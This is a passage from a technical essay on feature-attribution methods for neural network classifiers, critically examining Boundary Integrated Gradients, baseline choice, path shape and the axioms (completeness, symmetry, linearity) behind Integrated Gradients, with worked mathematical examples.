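| $(3, 1)$ | $(9, 4)$ | $(4.68, 8.32)$ |
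| $(0, 3.25)$ | $(0, 13)$ | $(4.68, 8.32)$ |
| $(-1, 4)$ | $(-3, 16)$ | $(4.68, 8.32)$ |

At $(0, 3.25)$ the first feature is zero, like a black pixel, so zero-baseline IG must give it an attribution of zero. BIG gives it 4.68 because lowering it below zero would bring the input closer to the boundary. At $(-1, 4)$ the first feature makes the margin 3 smaller than it would be if the feature were zero, but BIG still gives it 4.68.

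Since squares are never negative, BIG never gives a negative score for a linear classifier, even to a feature with a negative weight. The heat map therefore cannot show evidence against the predicted class, and BIG does better on tests that reward positive scores for this reason alone. As in the two-region example, the scores are also not proportional to the components of the boundary's normal. A normal of $(3, 4)$ would split the credit 43% to 57%, but BIG splits it 36% to 64%.

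The formula assumes that the search for a boundary point is unrestricted. If the two features were pixel intensities, which cannot be negative, the only boundary point in the allowed range would be $(0, 0)$. BIG would then give the same attributions, $(9, 4)$, as zero-baseline IG.

In a nonlinear classifier, the displacement from an exact nearest point still runs along the normal there, provided the boundary has no corner at that point. Let $d$ be the distance to the boundary, $n$ the gradient of the margin at the nearest point, and $\bar g_i$ the average slope in feature $i$ along the path. Then

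$$\mathrm{BIG}_i(x) = \frac{d}{\|n\|}\, n_i\, \bar g_i$$

A score is negative only if the average slope has the opposite sign to the slope at the boundary. This can happen even when the boundary is perfectly flat. Consider the margin

$$m(x) = (x_1 + x_2)\, e^{x_2 - x_1}$$

The exponential is always positive, so this classifier makes the same decisions as one with the margin $x_1 + x_2$. For the input $(2, 2)$, the nearest boundary point is $(0, 0)$ in both cases. BIG gives $(2, 2)$ for the plain sum. With the exponential factor, the average gradient along the path is $(-1, 3)$, so BIG gives $(-2, 6)$. BIG's scores therefore depend on how the margin changes between the boundary and the input, as well as on where the boundary lies.

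### Two different questions

Zero-baseline IG measures how much each feature's value, compared with zero, added to the score. BIG measures how much of the lost margin would come from each feature if the smallest possible change overturned the decision. In the linear example, both attributions are correct. The second feature matters more for overturning the decision because its weight is larger, and the first contributes more to the score because its value is three times as large.

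The first question makes sense only if zero is a meaningful reference value, which it often is not. The second needs a meaningful measure of distance, and distance depends on the features' units. Suppose we express $x_1$ in units one tenth the size, so the input becomes $(30, 1)$ and the weights $(0.3, 4)$. The classifier has not changed, and zero-baseline IG still gives $(9, 4)$. But BIG now gives about $(0.07, 12.93)$, and the first feature's share drops from 36% to 0.6%. This matters less for images, because pixels share a common scale. For a table that lists age in years beside income in dollars, BIG's ranking could depend mostly on the units chosen.

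### Which score to attribute

In the linear example, we attribute the margin, but Wang and colleagues attribute the predicted class's score before softmax, $f_c$, whose gradient need not be normal to the boundary. By completeness, BIG's attributions therefore sum to $f_c(x) - f_c(x')$, which is not guaranteed to be positive.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2023) give a three-class example in *MFABA*. An attack changes the scores of classes A, B and C from $(0.4, 0.5, 0.55)$ to $(0.5, 0.65, 0.6)$. The decision switches from C to B even though C's score rises. The table compares three quantities that an attribution method could divide among the features.

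| Quantity | At the input | After the attack | Total to attribute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score of C before softmax | 0.55 | 0.60 | $-0.05$ |
| Softmax probability of C | 0.3556 | 0.3383 | 0.0173 |
| Margin of C | 0.05 | $-0.05$ | 0.10 |

When computed on the score before softmax, the attributions sum to a negative number. The features then seem, on balance, to count against class C, even though the difference between the two inputs makes the classifier choose C. Zhu and colleagues recommend using the softmax probability instead, which falls from the input to the boundary in this case because it takes the rival classes into account. They find the same fault in IG, but Sundararajan and colleagues defined IG for an output between 0 and 1, such as a softmax probability.

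Using softmax probabilities does not always fix the problem. Suppose the probabilities of C, B and A change from 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 to 0.45, 0.46 and 0.09. The decision again switches from C to B, even though the probability of C has gone up. This cannot happen with only two classes, because any gain for one is a loss for the other. The margin works for any number of classes, since it is positive at the input and zero or negative at the baseline.

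Using the margin as the score also follows the advice of Sundararajan and colleagues to choose a baseline with a score near zero, because the margin is zero on the boundary. A softmax probability would be close to one half there if the class ties with one serious rival.

Softmax does suit BIG's purpose in one way. With two classes, the probability rises fastest at the boundary and flattens as the margin grows, so gradients near the boundary count for more. In the earlier two-region example, the left-hand region, where the normal is $(2, 1)$, supplies 53% of the total if BIG attributes the margin and 80% if it attributes the probability. The first feature's share rises only from 74% to 77%.

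### Objections to an adversarial baseline

Sundararajan and colleagues warned in 2017 that an adversarial baseline could leave artefacts in the heat map, such as traces of the microscope in their elephant example. BIG avoids this fault because its baseline is a slightly altered copy of the input and contains no second object. The alteration itself can still show in the heat map, because every BIG score has $x_i - x'_i$ as a factor. In a linear classifier with an exact search, the alteration is proportional to the weights, so it carries information about the classifier. In a deep network, it also depends on chance details of the search. A pixel that the search left unchanged scores zero, however steep its gradient, just as a black pixel does with a black baseline.

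Sundararajan and colleagues also warned in 2017 that a baseline should convey no signal. They based this requirement on how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened if the cause had been absent. They also described a natural baseline as one where the prediction is neutral, and took the black image to have both properties. A boundary baseline gives a neutral prediction but still conveys almost all of the image's signal. BIG's scores therefore do not divide credit among everything in a photograph, and an object could receive little credit even if removing it would change the prediction. This is a serious objection if the user wants to know what the image contributed, but not if the user wants to know what keeps the image on its side of the boundary.

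Points near the boundary may also be unlike anything in the training data. *medXGAN* (Dravid, Schiffers and colleagues, 2022) proposed realistic baselines for this reason, according to *Global Counterfactual Directions* (Sobieski and Biecek, 2024). A black baseline is arguably worse, because the straight path from it runs through a long series of darkened images, while BIG's path stays about half a unit from a real photograph on the standard ImageNet network. But distance in pixel space is a poor guide here, because a classifier can treat two nearly identical images very differently. An attribution that depends on this behaviour is informative about the classifier's weaknesses but may be much less informative about how it handles ordinary photographs.

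Finally, the search replaces one arbitrary choice with several. Wang and colleagues say that BIG frees users from selecting a baseline, and they count it as an advantage that BIG works with any boundary search. But a search needs a norm, which defines what "nearest" means. They use the L2 norm. In the linear example, two other common norms lead to different baselines and different scores:

| Norm | What it measures | Nearest boundary point | BIG scores |
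|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | straight-line distance | $(1.44, -1.08)$ | $(4.68, 8.32)$ |
| L∞ | largest change to any feature | $(1.14, -0.86)$ | $(5.57, 7.43)$ |
| L1 | sum of absolute changes | $(3, -2.25)$ | $(0, 13)$ |

With the L1 norm, the smallest change that reaches the boundary alters only the feature with the largest weight, so that feature receives all the attribution. With the L∞ norm, every feature moves equally far, and the scores are proportional to the absolute weights, 3 to 4. Wang and colleagues regard this proportion as correct for a linear classifier, so the L∞ norm would support their argument better than the norm they chose.

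The choices of radius and attack are less troubling. Once the norm is fixed, the target is the nearest boundary point, and the closer of two boundary points is the better approximation to it. No similar comparison can decide between a black baseline and a white one. However, the failures on the standard ImageNet network suggest that users still cannot be sure a search has come close enough for the scores to be reliable.

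Wang and colleagues can point to their photograph of two dogs against these objections, since BIG credited the dog whose removal changed the prediction. In their other examples, IG gave more credit to a dog when the baseline was the opposite colour, and more to the background when the baseline matched the dog. When they masked one of the two dogs, IG still gave considerable credit to the masked area with either a black or a white baseline, and BIG did not.

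Masking a dog tests what happens when an object is absent, which is the question behind ordinary IG rather than BIG, so BIG's success on the test counts in its favour. In this photograph, at least, the smallest change that overturned the decision was concentrated on the dog, and search artefacts did not hide it. But the comparison used only one search procedure, so it does not show that another norm or attack would also have highlighted the dog.

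### The boundary as a neutral stimulus

Another reason to place the baseline on the boundary is to use an input that favors neither class. Izzo, Lipani and colleagues proposed this before BIG, in *A Baseline for Shapley Values in MLPs* (2020). Shapley values average a feature's effect over every order in which the features could change from their baseline values to their actual ones. Izzo and colleagues call an output neutral if it is the threshold at which the user's decision changes, and they treat a neutral output as missing information because it doesn't help the user choose.

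They also note that a single-layer perceptron (a linear model followed by one activation function) has infinitely many neutral inputs if it has more than one continuous feature. In the linear example, $(0, 0)$ and $(1.44, -1.08)$ are both neutral. To narrow the choice, they add a fairness condition meant to keep differences between the features' distributions from biasing the Shapley values. They prove that, under some assumptions, a single-layer perceptron has a baseline that is neutral and also meets the fairness condition.

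Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, extend the idea to deeper networks and to IG. They recommend a baseline that lies on the decision boundary, falls within the data distribution, and is as close as possible to the input. They call the part of the boundary within the data distribution the "inner" boundary. They argue that training has done little to shape the network outside this region, so the boundary there is uninformative.

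The boundary point must be close to the input so that the path between them does not cross the boundary again. In a small example, Morasso and colleagues compare the gradients along two paths to the same input. On the path from the nearest boundary point, the gradient is largest at the start and then declines. On the path from a distant boundary point, it has two peaks, one at the start and another where the path crosses a different piece of the boundary. The integral along this second path therefore mixes gradients from two pieces with different orientations. Starting from the nearest point prevents this, because no part of the boundary lies closer to the input.

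Their search, Informed Baseline Search, uses the training data and needs no gradients. It works for two classes:

1. Start from a data point and compute the probability $p$ of class 1.
2. Pick a random example of the class that the network does not currently predict.
3. Move towards that example by a fraction $|p - 0.5|$ of the distance. At $p = 0.9$ the point moves 40% of the way, and at $p = 0.6$ it moves 10%.
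4. Repeat until $p$ is 0.5 to within a chosen precision.

The user runs the search many times and takes the boundary point closest to the input. The search can go round in circles if it has few examples to aim at, so an optional factor shrinks the steps over time. Morasso and colleagues prove that a boundary point exists between any two examples of opposite classes, and that the search cannot stop anywhere else. This does not prove that the search reaches the boundary, because the point can stall on the way if the steps shrink too quickly.

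Morasso and colleagues tested the search only on synthetic data. Two datasets had two features, and in one of these the data formed spirals. Another dataset had three features. The largest had 2,500 simulated brain images with 5,290 features, 53 of which carried information about the class. On the two-feature datasets, the points found by the search agreed with the boundary from SplineCAM, which computes it exactly in two dimensions. For the others, they relied on DeepView, which projects the data and the boundary onto a plane. DeepView had failed to locate the boundary correctly on the spirals, so its agreement with the search is weaker evidence.

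As evidence for the attributions themselves, Morasso and colleagues report that the nearest baseline gave only positive scores, while distant or random baselines gave both positive and negative scores. But the squared-weight formula produces positive scores for any linear classifier, whether or not the scores are useful. The exponential example also shows that the nearest point does not guarantee positive scores for nonlinear classifiers, although Morasso and colleagues say it does.

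The paper also aims for the sign of an attribution to show a doctor whether a larger hippocampus, a part of the brain, pushes the prediction towards "healthy" or towards Alzheimer's disease. A score that is positive in both cases cannot show this, so the paper advises users to examine the average gradient and the displacement separately, which both keep their signs.

The more basic difficulty is that a boundary point perhaps cannot be both close to the input and typical of the data. In two dimensions, with well-separated clusters, the nearest boundary point may well lie among the data. For photographs, the nearest point is an adversarial example. A search that moves between two photographs avoids adversarial examples but passes through blends of the two, which are not typical photographs either. Morasso and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet tested realistic data.

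### A baseline chosen without regard to the output

Cui and Fan (2026), in *The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation*, reject choosing a baseline by its output. Their main example is DETR, an object detector that returns a class score and box coordinates for each object. DETR still returns boxes and scores for a black image, so the black image is not a zero point for its outputs. They argue that it is almost impossible to find an image for which every output is zero. In their view, choosing a baseline with near-zero scores seems to work for image classifiers only because softmax pushes most class scores towards zero.

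Some researchers propose that the user choose a baseline input that suits the comparison of interest and accept whatever output it produces. An attribution then explains only the difference between the two outputs in terms of the difference between the two inputs. They prefer an all-zero image for general use but allow any other.

On this reading, BIG's scores explain why the classifier gives different answers to two images that look identical. Cui and Fan could accept that comparison, but not BIG's use of the output alone to select the second image. Their claim that such selection is almost impossible holds better for DETR's coordinates than for ordinary classifiers, where attacks routinely find points close to the boundary.

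One proposed measure of attribution quality is the attribution error, the gap between the sum of the attributions and the difference in outputs. An experiment on 1,194 images from COCO, a collection of photographs with labelled objects, attributed DETR's class probability to features inside the network. A version of IG had an error of 0.029 with features from the encoder, a late stage of DETR, and 0.271 with features from an earlier stage. ODAM, which uses a single gradient, had an error of 0.983.

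This is the completeness check again, so it detects poor numerical integration but cannot identify the right baseline. In the linear example, the attributions $(9, 4)$ and $(4.68, 8.32)$ both have an error of zero. Cui and Fan concede that comparing ODAM with their method is not strictly appropriate, because the two have different baselines.

### Realistic counterfactual baselines

A counterfactual is a version of the input that the model classifies differently because of a change that a person would find meaningful, such as a face that no longer smiles. A counterfactual baseline keeps BIG's comparison between two decisions but replaces the imperceptible alteration with a visible one. (IG2, described below with other search-path methods, also uses a counterfactual baseline.)

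Dravid and colleagues make such baselines for medical images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), a model trained to produce realistic images. Their GAN represents a patient's anatomy separately from the signs of disease that the classifier responds to. It can therefore produce a negative version of a positive scan with the same anatomy. The path to the original scan runs through the GAN's internal codes, so each intermediate image should also look like a scan. They call the method Latent Integrated Gradients (LIG). For images $x^1, \dots, x^m$ along the path, Sobieski and Biecek give its formula as

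$$\mathrm{LIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x^k)}{\partial x_i}$$

The formula averages gradients along a curved path but multiplies that average by the straight displacement. It is therefore not a path integral, and completeness can fail. For the product $x_1 x_2$ and the path $(t, t^2)$ from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$, the attributions approach $1/3$ and $1/2$ as the number of steps grows. These sum to $5/6$, although the output rises by 1.

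Sobieski and Biecek find counterfactuals without access to the classifier's gradients. They use a diffusion autoencoder, a generative model that stores an image's main content in a short code, typically of 512 numbers. Starting from one image, they make many small changes to its code, decode the results, and record the classifier's score and the visible difference for each. They train a small network to predict both quantities from the code. Its gradient gives a direction that lowers the score while changing the image as little as possible. The same direction also works for other images. On celebrity portraits, a single direction changed the decision for 96.0% of images when the classifier predicted age and 97.5% when it predicted smiling. On chest X-rays, the rate ranged from 74.7% to 91.4% depending on the finding.

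For attribution, they follow the direction until the class probability is close to zero. The baseline is then well beyond the boundary, so it meets the near-zero-score rule, and it is also realistic. In one portrait, the change removed a smile but also slightly altered the eyes, nose and hair clip. The attribution emphasised the teeth and the tip of the nose and gave the other changes almost no weight.

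Their formula, however, cannot separate the effects of pixels that change together. Without gradients, they estimate each pixel's slope by dividing the whole change in output between two neighbouring images by the change in that pixel, even though many pixels changed at once. On a straight path with equal steps, every pixel that changed would receive the entire difference in output as its score. The codes produce a curved path, so the scores vary in practice, but they depend on when each pixel changed relative to the output.

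A generative model also adds its own errors to the baseline. Murtaza (2026), in *Seeing What Shouldn't Be There*, reports that existing counterfactual methods have trouble producing plausible images, and proposes a GAN for tuberculosis and brain-tumour scans. Murtaza wants the attribution to show all the visible signs of disease, including those a classifier can ignore because a few features are enough for its decision. That would help a radiologist, but it would no longer explain the classifier. Dravid and colleagues, by contrast, say their maps reflect what the classifier responds to, including its biases and errors, rather than the actual signs of the disease.

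## What a straight path can and cannot capture

BIG changes IG's baseline but keeps its straight path. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AttEXplore*, say this resolves the choice of baseline, but they count it as a weakness that the path "remains linear". They say a nonlinear path would weight features more accurately and capture more of the model's nonlinear behaviour. They cite Adversarial Gradient Integration (AGI), an attribution method that integrates along the route an attack takes through input space, as support.

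IG can capture nonlinear behavior along a straight path. In the one-ReLU example, the output rises and then flattens along the path, and IG accounts for the whole rise. The objection to straight paths therefore has to be more specific, and it could take at least three forms. A straight path might miss the places where the gradients matter, wrongly divide an effect that several features produce together, or be unsuitable for a curved decision boundary.

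### When the path makes no difference

For some functions, every path between the same two endpoints gives the same attributions. None of the papers discussed here sets out the proof, but it is short. Suppose the function is a sum of one-feature functions:

$$F(x) = b + \sum_i g_i(x_i)$$

Linear functions have this form, with $g_i(x_i) = w_i x_i$, but each $g_i$ can also be highly nonlinear. The slope in feature $i$ is $g_i'(x_i)$, whatever the values of the other features. Along any path $\gamma$ from $x'$ to $x$, the attribution is therefore

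$$A_i^{\gamma}(x) = \int_0^1 g_i'(\gamma_i(\alpha))\, \frac{d\gamma_i(\alpha)}{d\alpha}\, d\alpha = g_i(x_i) - g_i(x'_i)$$

Only the endpoints appear in the result. The path may bend or double back without changing any score.

Methods that use no path often agree with these scores too. Sundararajan and colleagues also ask for linearity, which means that the attributions for a sum of two functions equal the sums of the attributions for each function. Any method that satisfies linearity and completeness, and gives zero to features the function ignores, must assign the whole change in $g_i$ to feature $i$. Shapley values meet all three conditions.

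A curved decision boundary is therefore no proof that the path matters. Take the margin

$$m(x) = x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 1$$

The boundary is a circle of radius 1. For the input $(2, 0)$, the nearest boundary point is $(1, 0)$, and BIG gives scores of $(3, 0)$. Every curved path between those two points gives the same scores, because the margin is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature.

The path matters when features interact, meaning that the slope in one feature depends on the value of another. With two features, Green's theorem (which turns an integral around a loop into one over the enclosed area) gives the size of the effect. If two paths $\gamma$ and $\delta$ share their endpoints and do not otherwise cross, and $R$ is the area between them, then for a smooth function

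$$\left|A_1^{\gamma} - A_1^{\delta}\right| = \left|\iint_R \frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial x_1\, \partial x_2}\, dx_1\, dx_2\right|$$

A curved path can give different scores from the straight path only if features interact somewhere between the two. A ReLU network is linear inside each activation region, so its features interact only where regions meet. Two paths with the same endpoints therefore give identical scores if both stay within a single region.

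BIG's path is only about half a unit long on the standard ImageNet network. For a smooth model, a detour matters less when the paths are short, because halving the length of both paths roughly halves the scores but cuts the difference between the two paths' scores to about a quarter. This isn't guaranteed for a ReLU network, because its gradient can jump over any distance, however short. The gradient at an ImageNet photograph is at an angle of about 44 degrees to the gradient at its boundary point, which shows that the path's shape can affect BIG's scores, but not by how much.

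### How a path divides a joint effect

Let $F(x, y) = x y^2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. The slopes are $y^2$ in $x$ and $2xy$ in $y$. On the straight path, both features equal $t$, so

$$A_x = \int_0^1 t^2\, dt = \tfrac{1}{3}, \qquad A_y = \int_0^1 2t^2\, dt = \tfrac{2}{3}$$

On the curved path $x = t^2$, $y = t$, the first feature lags behind the second:

$$A_x = \int_0^1 t^2 \cdot 2t\, dt = \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad A_y = \int_0^1 2t^3\, dt = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

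Now $x$ does most of its rising when $y$ is already high and the slope in $x$ is steep, so it earns more. The difference of $1/6$ is the integral of the mixed derivative, $2y$, over the area between the paths. More extreme paths give more extreme answers:

| Path from $(0, 0)$ to $(1, 1)$ | Score of $x$ | Score of $y$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x$ rises first, then $y$ | 0 | 1 |
| Straight | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| $x = t^2$, $y = t$ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
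| $y$ rises first, then $x$ | 1 | 0 |

All four answers are complete, and all four paths use exact gradients of the same nonlinear function. Curving the path divides the same joint effect in different proportions. It does not capture an effect that the straight path missed, so preferring those proportions requires some other reason.

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) shows that IG, which uses the straight path, divides a product of powers among the features in proportion to their exponents, which are 1 and 2 for $xy^2$. In the paper's example, $(x_1 - x'_1)^{100}(x_2 - x'_2)$, each feature exceeds its baseline value by 2, and IG gives the first feature $100/101$ of the output and the second $1/101$. Shapley values give each feature half, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call naive.

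The rule extends to smooth functions that can be written as a Taylor series, which is a sum of such products in powers of each feature's distance from the baseline. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that splits each product's value among the features in proportion to their exponents and whose scores for longer and longer Taylor approximations converge to its scores for the function itself. ReLU networks have no Taylor series at their creases, but if we replace each ReLU with increasingly close smooth approximations, the IG scores converge to those of the original network, provided that the straight path does not run along a crease.

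So IG's straight path already accounts for nonlinear effects of every order, dividing them among the features by the exponent rule. One can reject that rule, and Shapley values use a different one. With a boundary baseline, the exponent rule applies to powers of the distance from the boundary point.

### Gradients away from the line

A straight path can still give no credit to a feature that affects the output. The function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ behaves like a logical "and", because its output is high only if both features are high. Sundararajan and colleagues consider it with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$. Along the straight path, $x_1$ is the smaller feature, so the output responds only to $x_1$, and IG gives it the whole score of 1. The second feature receives nothing, although returning it to zero would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

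Only a path that leaves the straight line can give $x_2$ any credit. If $x_1$ rises first, the output stays at zero until $x_2$ starts to rise, so $x_2$ receives all the credit. Shapley values average this path with the one where $x_2$ rises first, and give each feature $1/2$. IG credits only the feature that limits the output, while Shapley values also credit the other feature because the output would be zero without it. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between the two methods' answers somewhat subjective.

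Sundararajan and Najmi repeat the comparison for the input $(5, 1)$ and report Shapley scores of 2.5 and $-1.5$. These scores are wrong. Under the paper's own definition, both features should again receive $1/2$, because the output is zero if either feature is zero.

A path that is straight in pixel space is usually not straight inside the network. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, discuss conductance, a version of IG that scores internal neurons. As the input moves along its straight line, a hidden layer's activations trace a path that may curve and double back, and conductance is the path integral along it. When BIG moves the input in a straight line, the layers after that hidden layer already receive a nonlinear path.

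None of this determines which gradients an attribution should include. Other authors bend the path because some points on the straight line do not raise the loss, or because the line passes through inputs unlike the data.

### Straight paths and curved boundaries

If BIG's baseline is the exact nearest boundary point, no part of the boundary lies closer to the input, so the straight path between them never enters another class's region, however sharply the boundary curves.

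An approximate search loses this guarantee. If the nearest boundary point is at distance $d$ but the search returns one at a greater distance $d'$, only the part of the path within $d$ of the input is guaranteed to stay in the input's class region. The rest, a fraction $1 - d/d'$ of the path, may cross into another class's region. If the point is 5% too far away, this fraction is at most 5%. On CIFAR-10, where PGD alone overestimated the distance to the boundary more than threefold, about 71% of the path from the point it found would have no guarantee.

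Crossing the circular boundary can change the feature scores. For the input $(2, 0)$, suppose that a poor search returns $(0, 1)$, at a distance of 2.24 instead of 1. The first 40% of the path lies inside the circle, where the model predicts the other class, and the path leaves the circle at $(0.8, 0.6)$. The margin is zero at both ends of this stretch, so the contributions sum to zero, with $0.64$ for the first feature and $-0.64$ for the second. The final scores are therefore $(4, -1)$ instead of $(3, 0)$.

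Bending the path around the circle would not change the attributions. The margin is a sum of one-feature functions, so any path from $(0, 1)$ to $(2, 0)$ gives $(4, -1)$. The error comes from the baseline, and only a better search for the baseline can correct it.

A straight path also does not capture how the boundary bends. BIG touches the boundary at one point, where the circle's normal is parallel to $(1, 0)$, and its scores do not show that the normal points in other directions elsewhere. A single curved path from the boundary to the input has the same limitation. Integrating along the boundary itself would not measure its shape either, because the margin is zero everywhere along it, so the scores must sum to zero.

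### Symmetry and the claim that only the straight path has it

Wang and colleagues defend the straight path because it preserves symmetry. Their example is $\min(x, y)$ with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 1)$. If $x$ rises first, $x$ receives 0 and $y$ receives 1, although the features are interchangeable. Wang and colleagues say the straight path gives 1 to both, but those scores would break completeness because they sum to 2 and the output rises by only 1.

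The IG formula does not produce the symmetric answer of $1/2$ each, because the straight path runs along the line $x = y$, where the gradient of the minimum is undefined. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn point out the same problem for the maximum of two features. A smooth approximation of the minimum gives $1/2$ each. Software usually sets the slope of a ReLU at zero to 0, so a network that computes the minimum as $x - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - y)$ gives $(1, 0)$, and one that computes it as $y - \mathrm{ReLU}(y - x)$ gives $(0, 1)$.

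To prove that only the straight path always preserves symmetry, Sundararajan and colleagues take a baseline of all zeros and an input of all ones:

1. If a path between these points is not straight, two features have different values somewhere along it. Choose a stretch on which $x_i$ is ahead of $x_j$, and on which both start at a value $a$ and end at a value $b$.
2. Construct a function that changes only on this stretch and equals $(x_i - a)(x_j - a)$ there. Swapping the two features leaves it unchanged.
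3. The lagging feature, $x_j$, does more of its rising when the other is already high, so it receives the larger score. The path therefore violates symmetry.

As printed, the function in the second step jumps when the larger feature reaches $b$. Restricting each feature to the range from $a$ to $b$ before multiplying removes the jump, and the argument then works for any path on which no feature reverses direction.

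A more serious problem is that the proof covers only features with equal baseline values and equal input values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn report that Lerma and Lucas (2021) used this gap to construct other symmetric path methods, which are straight for such features and curved otherwise. One simple rule of this kind, which is not theirs, is

$$\gamma_i(t) = x'_i + (x_i - x'_i)\, t^{\,1 + |x_i - x'_i|}$$

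Under this rule, features whose input values are farther from their baseline values change more slowly at first. Two features with the same baseline value and the same input value change together, so they receive equal scores whenever swapping them leaves the model's output unchanged. For the product $x_1 x_2$, with baseline $(0, 0)$ and input $(1, 3)$, the rule gives scores of $(1, 2)$, while IG gives $(1.5, 1.5)$.

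Lundstrom and Razaviyayn tried a stronger version of symmetry and found that IG was still not the only method that satisfied it. They singled out IG by adding affine scale invariance, which requires the scores to stay the same when a feature's units or zero point change, for example from Fahrenheit to Celsius. The rule above violates this requirement. If we measure $x_2$ in units three times as large, the input becomes $(1, 1)$ and the scores change to $(1.5, 1.5)$. To satisfy affine scale invariance, a method must use the same path shape for all inputs and baselines, stretched to fit each pair. Symmetry then requires that shape to be straight. The theorem applies to monotone paths, on which no feature reverses direction.

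This helps BIG less than it helps IG. BIG's path is straight, but its baseline depends on the features' units, as in the earlier linear example. BIG as a whole therefore violates the property that Lundstrom and Razaviyayn needed to single out the straight path.

### Why use a path at all?

Sundararajan and colleagues (2017) also claim that path methods are the only ones that satisfy completeness, linearity and implementation invariance and give zero attribution to unused features. They took this from a theorem by Friedman (2004) about sharing the cost of a project among participants. In that setting, the baseline is zero, costs never fall as demand rises, and nobody pays a negative share. Lundstrom and colleagues observe that none of these conditions holds for neural networks in general.

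They take the claim to be about averages over monotone paths, since Friedman's theorem is about those paths, and show that it is false. A path that doubles back satisfies all four properties but can give scores that no average over monotone paths could. For the product $x_1 x_2$, let a path start at $(0, 0)$, go once around the unit square through $(1, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 1)$, and then take the diagonal to $(1, 1)$. The scores are $(-1/2,\ 3/2)$. The first feature gets a negative score, although raising it never lowers the output anywhere in the square.

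A path that doubles back can also violate sensitivity. Lundstrom and colleagues point out that completeness implies sensitivity for monotone paths but not for all complete methods, contrary to what the 2017 paper argued. Take $\min(x_1, x_2)$ again, with baseline $(0, 3)$ and input $(1, 3)$. If $x_2$ drops to 0, $x_1$ rises to 1, and $x_2$ then returns to 3, the whole score goes to $x_2$, even though only $x_1$ differs between the baseline and the input. This matters for methods that integrate along an attack's route, because an attack may raise a pixel's value at one step and lower it at the next.

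Lundstrom and colleagues repair the claim by adding a property called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no feature receive a negative score if moving features from the baseline towards the input never lowers the output. For smooth functions, the methods that satisfy this property, completeness, linearity and the zero-score requirement are exactly the averages over monotone paths. The result extends to ReLU networks if, for almost all the paths, the portion lying where the network is not differentiable has zero length. IG uses one path, while Shapley values average over the $n!$ staircase paths that change $n$ features one at a time. The repaired theorem allows both, as well as single curved paths.

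Choosing the straight path therefore requires a further assumption. One option is proportionality, which requires each feature's score to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For $(x_1 + x_2)^3$ at the input $(5, 1)$, Sundararajan and Najmi compute IG scores of $(180, 36)$, which have the same 5-to-1 ratio as the input, and Shapley scores of $(170, 46)$, which do not. Proportionality makes sense if the features are sums of money that investors put into the same fund. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, who use it in another of their proofs, acknowledge that it seems less natural in machine learning.

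Sundararajan and Najmi also describe a more intuitive link between the two methods. They divide each feature's change into many small steps and average the attributions over all orders of those steps, as Shapley values do with whole features. As the steps get smaller, the paths from random orders concentrate around the straight line, and for a smooth function the average approaches IG.

### Paths and baselines computed from the model

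All these theorems assume a path that may depend on the input and the baseline but not on the model. AGI's path comes from the model's gradients, so the theorems do not apply to it. A curved path alone does not break symmetry, although Wang and colleagues infer from the 2017 theorem that AGI's nonlinear path should do so. Suppose two features are interchangeable and start with equal values. Their slopes are then equal, so an attack that follows the gradient moves both by the same amount. They remain equal at every step and receive equal scores, even if the path curves in other directions. A random starting point could break the symmetry by giving the two features different initial values.

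The same limit on the theorems affects BIG, because its baseline comes from the model. Wang and colleagues say that BIG satisfies all the axioms that IG does. This is true for any fixed baseline, but BIG chooses a new baseline for each model and input. At the input $(3, 1)$, BIG gives the attributions $(3, 0)$ for the margin $x_1$ and $(0, 1)$ for the margin $x_2$, so linearity requires $(3, 1)$ for the margin $x_1 + x_2$. BIG instead gives $(2, 2)$, so it violates linearity even for linear classifiers.

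Symmetry fails as well. Consider the margin

$$m(x, y) = 1 - \max(x, y)$$

at the input $(0.5, 0.5)$. The features are interchangeable and have equal values. Two boundary points tie for nearest, $(1, 0.5)$ and $(0.5, 1)$, each at a distance of 0.5. If the search returns the first, only $x$ changes along the path, and BIG gives $(0.5, 0)$. If it returns the second, BIG gives $(0, 0.5)$.

Formally, IG does not violate symmetry here, because the two features' baseline values differ. But the user of BIG supplies only a model and an input, both symmetric, and gets an asymmetric explanation. Averaging over the two tied baselines would restore symmetry, with scores of $(0.25, 0.25)$. This matches Lundstrom and colleagues' version of symmetry for random baselines, which requires equal scores only if swapping the two features leaves the distribution of baselines unchanged. However, BIG is defined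 with a single baseline, and a search that returns only the closest example it found will not report a tie.

Exact ties are rare, but near-ties cause a related problem. Let the margin be $1 - x^2 - y^2$, which is smooth and has a circular boundary around the origin. At the input $(0.01, 0)$, the nearest boundary point is $(1, 0)$, and BIG assigns almost the whole margin to $x$. At $(0, 0.01)$, it assigns almost all of it to $y$. These inputs are 0.014 apart, and IG's scores could hardly differ between them with a fixed baseline. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG's scores change at a bounded rate as the input moves if the baseline is fixed and the model's gradient changes at a bounded rate. The proof does not apply to BIG because its baseline can jump from one part of the circle to another, and a curved path would not prevent the jump.

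### Averaging over baselines on the line

*Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (Kamalov, Thabtah and colleagues, 2026) keeps the straight path but averages IG over many baselines on it, drawn at random between an ordinary baseline $x'$ and the input. This is meant to make the scores less noisy and less dependent on one baseline.

They prove that the average contains no new gradients. IG from a point at fraction $s$ of the way along covers only the stretch from $s$ to 1. The gradient at fraction $\alpha$ therefore counts only for baselines that lie before it. If $G(\alpha)$ is the probability of drawing such a baseline, the average is

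$$\mathrm{PSIG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 G(\alpha)\, \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

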